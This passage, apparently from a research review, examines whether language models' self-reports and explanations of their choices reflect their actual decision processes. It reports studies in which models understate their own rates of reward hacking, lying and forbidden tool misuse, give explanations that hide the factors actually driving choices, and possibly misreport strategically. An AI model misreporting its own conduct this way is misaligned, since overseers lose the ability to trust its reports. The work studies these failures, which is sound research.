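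They tested this idea on a 40-layer model that had failed to report its weights. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, but training only later layers did not. In the experiments with numerical functions, Wang and colleagues similarly found that Gemma could describe $3x + 2$ after they trained a single early layer, but hardly ever after they trained all the layers. However, they think training all the layers probably failed because it fitted the examples too closely.

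In the main test, for each of 32 new characters, the researchers trained a small addition to the earlier copy and another to the later copy, using the same data. They kept only pairs in which both versions chose well but only the later one reported accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the addition contributed to the model's choices and to its reports. A similarity of 1 between these two patterns would mean that choices and reports relied on the parts in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that the patterns were unrelated.

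The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The researchers also switched on only the parts of the model that mattered most for one task and measured how well it did the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover a given share of the full effect.

This is direct evidence that a model's reports can draw on some of the same mechanisms as its choices. However, all the accurate reporters were built on the later copy and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier copy, so the gap in similarity could reflect some other effect of longer training. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing characters within the earlier copy, which reported some characters' weights much more accurately than others'. Similarity correlated with accuracy there,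 but only at 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

The test is also better at separating groups than at judging a single model. If the similarity scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. The researchers say that a low score is not strong evidence against a report.

### Whether the model is reciting a stored fact

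Even an accurate report of trained-in weights might not depend on the process that makes the choices. Training on Macbeth's choices could teach the model to choose condos with low ceilings on his behalf and, separately, to store the fact that he likes low ceilings. When asked about the weights, the model could repeat that fact without using the process that makes its choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing because the training produces a correct report without going through the process the report describes. They note that Betley and colleagues had already raised this possibility about their own results.

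Using fictional characters strengthens this objection. A person who read 50 of Macbeth's property decisions could report that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings without ever choosing a condo for him. The model was trained on that kind of record. Asking for reports in a new context window prevents the model from rereading the record, but it may already have inferred the preference during training.

The objection fails if the model also uses the stored fact to choose, because reciting the fact then correctly describes what drives the choice. The objection applies only if the model chooses using one store of information and describes its choices using another. This may have happened in the earlier copy of Qwen3, where the choices depended most on layer 49 and the reports on layer 38. In the later copy, both depended most on layer 38, which suggests a common source.

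A separate stored fact could still predict the model's choices well until something changed the choices but not the fact. There are signs of this in *Strangers to Themselves*, where training a model on records of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the model partly described its earlier behaviour.

For simple tendencies, researchers disagree about what the internal evidence means. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to make risky or safe choices has almost the same effect as adding one pattern to its internal activations, whatever the text. When they trained such a pattern directly, using only examples of choices, the model also described itself as risky or safe. For a model trained to be safe, the words most closely associated with the pattern included "cautious" and "lowering".

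Lindsey takes this as a sign that the self-description comes at least partly from introspection. But a general push towards the idea of caution could make a model both choose the safe option and write "safe" when asked about itself, without the model detecting anything about how it chooses. The experiment is consistent with both explanations. A single push like this could hardly explain how the models in Plunkett's study reported 500 different weights for 100 agents, though, so those reports need a more specific explanation.

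Morris and Plunkett argue that a convincing test must change the model in a way that could produce the right report only through introspection. They cite an experiment in which Lindsey added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The concept of capital letters is unrelated to injection, so adding it should not directly prompt the answer "yes". One reader objected that the added pattern could make the model more likely to mention capitals, and that it might say "yes" as a way to do so. Morris and Plunkett then added a note accepting that the experiment might not avoid this problem.

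Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, ran a version whose results are harder to explain away. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model which place it was. The concept gives no clue to the place, yet three models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. However, these models were detecting an artificial disturbance rather than describing how they make decisions. An equivalent test for decision weights is hard to design, because any training that makes a model choose low ceilings for Macbeth also teaches it to associate Macbeth with low ceilings.

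## Whether a model's explanation of one choice predicts its next ones

Outside experiments like these, researchers don't know which rule a model is following, so they can't check its explanation against a known answer. They can still test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model does in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their results are the closest measured counterpart to the finding that people's stated rules are informative on average but unreliable for any one person, although in models the unreliability applies to any one explanation.

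### How the test works

A model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The researchers then choose a second patient who differs in one or two respects. Another model, the predictor, predicts the first model's answer for the second patient twice, once from the two descriptions and the first answer, and again after also reading the explanation. The first model judges the second patient separately, so it can't simply continue its earlier text.

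Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit with the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. Explanations have added 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives an NSG of 30%, and a fall from 70% to 67% gives −10%.

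These are net figures. A gain of nine correct predictions in 100 could mean that explanations corrected nine mistakes and caused none, or that they corrected 20 and caused 11. The difference matters to someone relying on a single explanation, because in the second case it could lead them to a wrong prediction they would otherwise have got right.

The 18 models came from five families and included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of the seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, employees leaving a company and bank marketing, and the seventh covered moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases. Except in the dilemmas, both cases in a pair were existing records that differed in at most two features, which avoided implausible combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The researchers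 averaged the results over five predictors.

Without explanations, the predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Explanations raised this for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 37%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG, but another small model, Gemma 3 4B, had the highest. GPT-5.2 scored 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, so beyond a modest size, more capable models did not reliably give more useful explanations.

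### How much of the gain comes from the predictor

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, predictors given no explanation often expected its answer to change.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Wrongly expected a change, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 77% | 34% | 39% → 20% |
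| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 78% | 33% | 35% → 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 36% | 30% → 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 83% | 24% | 21% → 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 84% | 23% | 17% → 12% |

The NSG column is calculated from the published accuracies. A long, confident explanation may simply persuade a predictor that the first answer was firm. Telling the predictors to expect fewer changes might have produced some of the same gain without revealing anything about the model's rule. The two predictors that wrongly expected changes less often to begin with also gained less.

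Randomness in the models' answers explains only some of the predictors' remaining errors. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most common answer. That predictor's NSG would be 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 36% and 35% for predictors given the models' explanations. In most of the remaining errors, then, the model had a fairly consistent answer that its explanation did not reveal.

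### When another model writes the explanation

A plausible explanation might help a predictor regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different-family model that had given the same answer to the same case. They used the top three models from each family and excluded predictors related to the model under test or to the explainer.

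| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Advantage of own explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Outsiders' explanations therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Predictors were already right about 72% of the time, so the models' advantage in explaining themselves is roughly one extra correct prediction in 100. This advantage is small, but the confidence intervals exclude zero for every model family.

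One example shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation relied mainly on her having been there less than three years, and Sonnet's on her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. In the second case, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate education. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

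Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet kept their advantage when the researchers turned reasoning off, which suggests that it did not come from drawing on their own written reasoning.

As with the people in the home studies, however, the advantage could come from existing beliefs. GPT-5.2 could base its explanation on its general beliefs about staff turnover, and an outsider with slightly different beliefs would do slightly worse. The control shows that explanations contain something specific to the model, but not that the model has observed its own decision process.

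The outsiders also knew only one of the model's answers, whereas the human observers in Morris and colleagues' study had seen 100 choices. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave outsiders much more information. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 24,000 examples of whether particular changes to a prompt had altered Qwen's behaviour. Llama then predicted the effects of new changes on Qwen as well as Qwen did. The result was the same with the roles reversed. The study tested yes-or-no predictions, not written explanations, but it suggests that enough examples can make up for an outsider's small disadvantage.

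### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models for which they report it. It was highest in the smallest Qwen and Gemma models, and between 5.8% and 8.8% in the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models.

The label is a little too strong, because some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake the predictors would have made without them. But the predictors' errors overlap far more than chance would produce. With GPT-5.2's explanations, predictors were wrong about 18% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together in about 0.02% of cases, but this happened in 7.7%. Those cases account for over 40% of all the errors, so a second reader of the explanation would often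 make the same wrong prediction.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that the number of deaths was the same either way, and that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women in the car and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

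Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle of inaction in the first case and abandoned it in the second. Both models' choices fit a rule that neither had stated, "spare the women". Each model answered each version only once, so the reversals could be random, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models reversed in the same way.

This kind of failure is particularly bad because the stated principle is clear enough to give the reader a definite prediction, whereas a vague explanation would have left the reader less certain. In another dilemma where the victims differed only in gender, GPT-5.2 said it had picked arbitrarily. That may have been accurate, but a test that scores a single answer to the second case can't give credit for it.

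The dilemmas had the lowest NSG of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations on balance made its choices harder to predict, with an NSG of −30%, although its overall NSG was 34%. A model's explanations can therefore be informative on average but not on a particular subject.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced, although its explanation had not mentioned race or marital status. Two features changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered. Across the income dataset, changes in race, sex or age were not associated with more misleading explanations, but changes in education and occupation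 were. Most of these failures probably happen because it is hard to describe how the relevant factors combine, not because the explanations conceal a prejudice.

### What human readers gain

All five predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first after seeing its answer to a related question and again after seeing its explanation for that answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. With around 700 predictions at each stage, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. But the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

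The measured gain was far larger for language models acting as judges, averaging about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Hong and Roth let these judges decline to guess and counted every refusal as an error, so guessing more often could also raise their scores. In one condition, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 81% with the explanation, while the share of questions it guessed on rose from 57% to 91%. When it did guess, it was right 84% of the time without the explanation and 88% with it, so most of the apparent gain came from making more guesses.

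The judges' predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. Human readers may therefore gain less from explanations than the predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues, although the questions and the model also differed.

The volunteers' comments suggest why explanations helped in some cases and not others. People did well when an explanation contained a criterion that applied directly to the next question, but persuasive details could distract them. Hong and Roth give the example of a volunteer who read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, although the comparison didn't settle how it would answer.

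### Near cases, far cases and the point where the answer changes

An explanation should help most with cases close to the original. Mayne and colleagues tested this with Qwen 3 32B by allowing up to one, three or five features to differ, and the NSG fell as the limit rose. If only a person's salary changes, knowing that the model gave salary a lot of weight may be enough to predict its choice. If salary, age and job all change, the reader also needs to know how the model trades them off, and people reported their own trade-offs poorly too.

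But even in nearby cases, models have difficulty predicting exactly where their answers will change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), seven models judged every combination of a few features, such as age and education, so the researchers knew where each model's answers changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that it would give the opposite answer, and checked in a new context window whether it did.

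When there was no limit on the size of the change, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than necessary. Asked how a house would have to differ for its predicted price to exceed $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. o3 would value that house above $1.5 million, but the answer gives almost no information about where its threshold is.

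When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models usually changed too little. In the income dataset, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time. Unstable answers were not the main cause. When the researchers tested one model with 50 rewordings of the question, 91% of its failed alterations failed under every wording.

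These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is consistent with the gains in the 2026 study. A model may correctly report that higher blood pressure makes it more likely to predict heart disease, but not whether its answer changes at 125 or 135. The direction helps predict its answers in many nearby cases, but not in those close to the threshold.

The results also depend on what the explanation contains. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations from three small models helped a predictor guess each model's answer to a different question about the same Wikipedia passage. Explanations written after answering raised the predictor's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24.

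Much of that larger gain came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning raised the predictor's accuracy by 24 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points on the other two models' answers. In one case, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and Llama's reasoning already included the fact that the passage didn't mention such an office. The predictor could use that fact to predict the answer without learning anything about Llama's rule.

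Distance between the original and edited prompts can't explain the least favourable result, because even a small edit could change a model's behaviour a lot. Karvonen and colleagues used another model to search for unexpected behaviour in responses to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. They then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

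They then asked two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. The explanations did not help any of five predictors, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, judge which edits would change the behaviour. After the Qwen models were trained on the findings of such investigations, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong.

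This test was harder than the one with patients and employees because the behaviour was unusual by design and the cause could be almost any phrase in a long conversation. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, most cases had 8 to 13 features, and the model was instructed to list the most important ones. A model that names the right item from a short list may still fail to detect that its answer depends on the name of a variable.

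### What a reader can infer from one explanation

Suppose GPT-5.2 explains a decision about an employee, and we want to predict its decision in a similar case. On average over the seven datasets, predictors were right 73% of the time without its explanations and 82% with them. We can therefore reasonably give some weight to the factors it names, particularly if only one or two details change. Treating the explanation as a rule that covers every similar case, or relying on it in a moral dilemma, is much less reasonable.

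The model's stated confidence may help identify the more useful explanations. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 when it reported medium confidence. All the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models showed this pattern, but the smaller open models did not show it consistently. The reader's confidence is a poor guide, since the volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

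A reader with access to the model can best check its explanation by giving it a changed version of the case several times, each in a new conversation. The stated rule and a plausible alternative need to predict different choices in the changed case, as they did when the genders were swapped in the dilemma.

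## Whether a model's report is about itself or about AI systems in general

A model can describe its own behaviour correctly without any information about itself in particular. Suppose nearly all language models follow the majority in the exit scene. A model that outputs "I would follow the majority" will usually be right, but the same report would be just as likely to be right about any other model. The argument from people to models assumes that a report carries information about the speaker's own process, so this kind of accuracy is not enough to support it.

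The additional requirement is privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: people can feel their own, but others have to infer it. Researchers test models for privileged access with an observer control, usually a second model that makes the same prediction from the same information.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. For example, someone who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read it.

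They applied this standard to the example that Comșa and Shanahan accepted as introspection, in which a model infers its temperature setting from its own text. Whatever the real setting was, the four models they tested nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one. The models judged their own settings no better than other models did, and both kinds of judgement were no better than guessing.

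### Forecasts across nine evaluations

In a much broader test, *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and compared fifteen ways of predicting that behaviour. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

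In one evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. Whenever it is right, the user insists that a different option is correct, and the researchers record how often the model gives up its correct answer in each subject. A useful forecast would predict, for example, that the model gives in more often in law than in mathematics. Other evaluations measure knowledge of the same subjects, demographic bias in decisions about loans and jobs, lying under pressure, and "reward hacking", which here means picking a wrong answer because it earns more points. In the rest, models act as agents with software tools and have opportunities to break an airline's policy, misuse a forbidden tool or blackmail someone.

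The researchers scored each forecast by its correlation with the measured rates across subjects or situations. A forecast that gives the same number every time scores zero. Because the measured rates contain random error, the researchers also estimated a noise ceiling for each model in each evaluation, which is the correlation a perfect forecast would reach. They left out cases where error accounted for more than half the variation. They chose the wording of their questions using one part of the data and scored the methods once on the rest.

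| Source of the forecast | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test material | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the same material | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, shown the same material | 0.35 |
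| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the test material made the forecasts much better, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI systems in general did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), so the general question is about as good as the personal one, but not clearly better.

The figure of 0.35 looks more damaging than it is, because it comes from an average of many answers. If $n$ forecasts each have a correlation of $r$ with the behaviour and $\rho$ with one another, their average has a correlation of

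$$r_{\text{average}} = r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

The average of ten forecasts that each correlate 0.25 with a model's behaviour and 0.46 with one another would correlate 0.35 with that behaviour, even if no single forecast was better than the model's own. A fairer test is whether a model's forecasts about itself fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no difference, with correlations of 0.27 for the model's own behaviour and 0.25 for other models'.

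Models' forecasts on the general question did not fit the model that made them clearly better than they fit other models. They should have if each model had worked out what it would do itself and attributed the result to AI agents in general, so the score of 0.28 does not seem to reflect self-knowledge. The researchers also rewrote the descriptions for the six smaller models so that the word "you" appeared only in the final question, if at all. The personal and general questions still scored almost the same, at 0.07 and 0.06 from descriptions and 0.37 and 0.38 with the test material.

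The 0.53 in the last row relies on measurements that the models never saw, so self-reports shouldn't be held to it. But it is useful to anyone who has tested several similar models and wants to predict another one, because the average behaviour of the tested models was a much better guide than anything the new model said about itself.

### How much there was to know about each model

A model can't show self-knowledge in an evaluation where all models behave alike. To estimate how much of the behaviour was specific to each model, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

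$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and $c$ is the noise ceiling. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the others' average behaviour accounts for 44% of the predictable variation in the model's behaviour. The remaining 56% is an upper limit on what the model could report about itself, since it might be unable to describe some of its lasting peculiarities.

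| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Correlation, asked about itself | Correlation, asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Misuse of forbidden tools | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Airline agent, handing customers to staff | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Airline agent, breaking policy | about 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

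Both correlations come from models that had seen the test material. Models largely find the same subjects hard, so the knowledge evaluation was unlikely to reveal self-knowledge even if the models had it. A failure to find self-knowledge is stronger evidence that models lack it when the share is high.

In the two airline evaluations, which have high shares, asking about the model itself produced better forecasts. We would expect this if models had some self-knowledge, but each of these correlations is based on only seven situations per model, and other models' predictions about themselves did about as well or better (0.21 and 0.24). The models also saw only the start of each airline case, so they had to guess how a long conversation would develop.

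The evaluation of demographic bias is a better test. It has a high share, up to 33 comparisons per model and a single yes-or-no decision each time, so the models saw everything that mattered. The personal and general questions tied at 0.26. There was one hint of self-knowledge. After the researchers allowed for other models' behaviour, the self-predictions still had a correlation of 0.15 with the remaining variation, and of 0.12 across all the evaluations (interval 0.05 to 0.20). But a model could achieve this without self-knowledge, by reading the material carefully and noticing something that the average of the other models missed.

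Stronger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, self-reports from the three leading models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, those with more general knowledge tended to describe themselves more accurately (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

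### The self-flattering shift

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their predictions became more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and by 9 when they had the test material. In the knowledge evaluation, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 and 2 points respectively. There was almost no shift in the bias evaluation, where neither direction is flattering.

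The shift is measured relative to the general forecast, so the more flattering answer isn't always less accurate. Given only a description, models understated their own reward hacking by 2 points, but their forecasts for AI agents in general were 31 points above the models' own measured rates. Over all nine evaluations, the typical size of the error was 25 points for the personal question and 27 for the general one. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question because its errors are less one-sided, which seems right when the main worry is that a model will understate its bad behaviour.

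The clearest example is the misuse of forbidden tools. When the question included only a description, every model said it would not do this in any situation. These predictions were too low by an average of 42 points. A model's statement that it "would not" do something harmful therefore provides very little reassurance.

The models might contain more accurate information about themselves that training discourages them from reporting. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave six models a list of actions and asked only how many of them the model would take, then repeated this with the sensitive action added. The difference between the counts gives a rate for the sensitive action without the model having to report it directly. These rates did not correlate with behaviour (correlation 0.00, interval −0.09 to 0.10), which makes it less likely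 that the models had good self-knowledge that training kept them from reporting. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

Part of the problem may be how models interpret the question. In one comparison, 72% of answers to "would you" questions were exactly zero, compared with 49% for otherwise identical questions about AI assistants in general. Models may answer "How often would you lie?" with a principle and the general version with an estimate of frequency. A person who says "I never skip the queue" may likewise be stating a principle rather than reporting how often they do it.

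### Training a model to predict itself

The strongest case for privileged access came from an earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned models to answer questions about what they would do if given a certain prompt. The questions included what the second character of the model's answer would be and whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to respond without first writing out any reasoning or its answer to the prompt.

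The observer control was a second model trained on the same number of facts about the first model's behaviour. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour on new tasks with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy compared with 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

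In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. They did not train it on any predictions about its new behaviour, but its predictions still matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), so the model wasn't simply repeating memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why models could not beat a simple guess about the length of a long response or the name of a character in a story they would write, since they could hardly simulate such long outputs in one step. Models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared when the question was whether the model would change its answer after a user's hint or challenge. Llama predicted this about itself with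 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. GPT-4o and Llama were trained on different data and differ in many other ways, so GPT-4o might be worse at predicting Llama only because it is unlike Llama. A model very similar to Llama would be a better observer.

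"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, without fine-tuning them. For grammar, the study measured which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability, such as "the cats sleep" or "the cats sleeps". It then asked the model which sentence was better and checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities more closely than other models' probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a twin that differed only in the random numbers used to start its training. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

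This finding concerns models that nobody had trained to predict themselves, so it doesn't refute the 2024 result. But it shows that a model predicting itself better than a very different model can is only weak evidence that its reports are about itself in particular. A decisive test would be to train a model nearly identical to Llama on Llama's behaviour and see whether it predicted that behaviour as well as Llama does.

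Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of a single response rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model works out a single response as it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the report, but that no single computation of this kind contains a tendency across hundreds of situations. They did not test this hypothesis by looking inside the models.

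They also trained four models, three of them the same as before, on records of how often each had answered "yes" to various kinds of question about itself. They wanted to teach each model how much more readily it endorsed a behaviour when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no", because this gap differs a lot between models. All four became better at predicting this gap for new kinds of question. Llama's correlation, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

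But the training also changed the gap, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama and 4 to 12 in the others. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better, so a trained model doesn't always describe its old behaviour. Anyone who uses this kind of training has to measure the behaviour again afterwards.

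Some of the apparent gains elsewhere came from a model becoming easier to predict rather than better at describing itself. Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but forecasts of Gemma's behaviour based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma behave more like them.

### Simulating an answer and monitoring a process

Singh and colleagues accept that a self-advantage like the one in *Looking Inward* can meet the condition of privileged access, but they don't think this is enough for introspection in a strong sense. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from an internal representation about another internal representation, such as "my answer was a guess". A model can simulate its answer and read off the second letter without forming such a representation.

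They illustrate the difference with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could be right every time, and nobody who saw only the input could match its accuracy, but the rule would not represent its own states.

This distinction matters for experiments like Lindsey's, which test whether a model notices a thought injected into its activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B still often reported an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart, so their reports may reflect only that something was unusual.

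Predicting choices doesn't require second-order computation. If a model could reliably run through a new case internally and report the result, its forecasts would be valuable even if it monitored nothing. Privileged access matters more, because it determines whether we gain anything by asking this model rather than another. Whether models have such access without special training is still in dispute. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which deals with reports of low-level internal signals, leaves that question open.

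### Forecasting a tendency and explaining a choice

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanation helped predictors slightly more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that models' self-descriptions are generic. That finding comes from asking models how often they would do something across a whole class of situations. Mayne and colleagues asked a model for its reasons in a case it had just judged, then tested those reasons on a case that differed in one or two details.

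An exploratory analysis by Blandfort and Pawar suggests how a model's explanation could contain something specific to that model without any self-observation. They showed models questions from the knowledge evaluation and asked each to predict how a named model would score. Predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with actual scores when a model predicted its own, and 0.21 when it predicted another model's. But the predictions about other models correlated more strongly with the predictor's own scores (0.28) than with the scores they were supposed to predict, so the more accurate self-predictions may not reflect self-knowledge.

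A model that can't work out a chemistry question may treat it as hard and predict that others will fail too, so its own processing of the question affects its forecast whoever the forecast is about. The evidence for this is tentative because it comes from the data the researchers used to develop their methods, and the self-advantage in this evaluation shrank to 0.03 in the final test. Still, the same could happen with explanations if, for example, a model's general beliefs about staff turnover shape both its predictions and the reasons it gives.

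The two results also differ less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had an advantage of about one extra correct prediction in 100, which they could detect only because they had thousands of cases. *Strangers to Themselves* compared far fewer models and situations, so it could have missed an equally small advantage.

People had a much clearer advantage over outside observers. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people who had made 100 choices reported their weights more accurately than observers who had watched all of those choices. In the nearest equivalent for models, a model and Claude Sonnet 4 both read a record of the model's past behaviour and predicted the rest. Claude's predictions correlated more strongly with the model's actual behaviour (0.28) than the model's own predictions did (0.19). Claude may have been better at reading records,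 so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read their own records and one another's. They predicted about equally well from both (0.24 and 0.25).

That comparison is a little unfair to the models. The people had made their choices minutes earlier and could remember what they had paid attention to. A model that reads its record in a new conversation is more like someone reading a log of decisions they have forgotten. Such a person might still know their own tastes, and the models showed no sign of an equivalent advantage. But the models had no memory of making the choices, which was one of the main sources of information people could use.

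When a report describes a broad tendency, there is much less evidence for models than for people that it carries information about the speaker's own decision process. The evidence is stronger in narrower cases. Plunkett's models reported arbitrary weights that they could not have inferred from general knowledge about AI systems, although only after training had instilled those weights.

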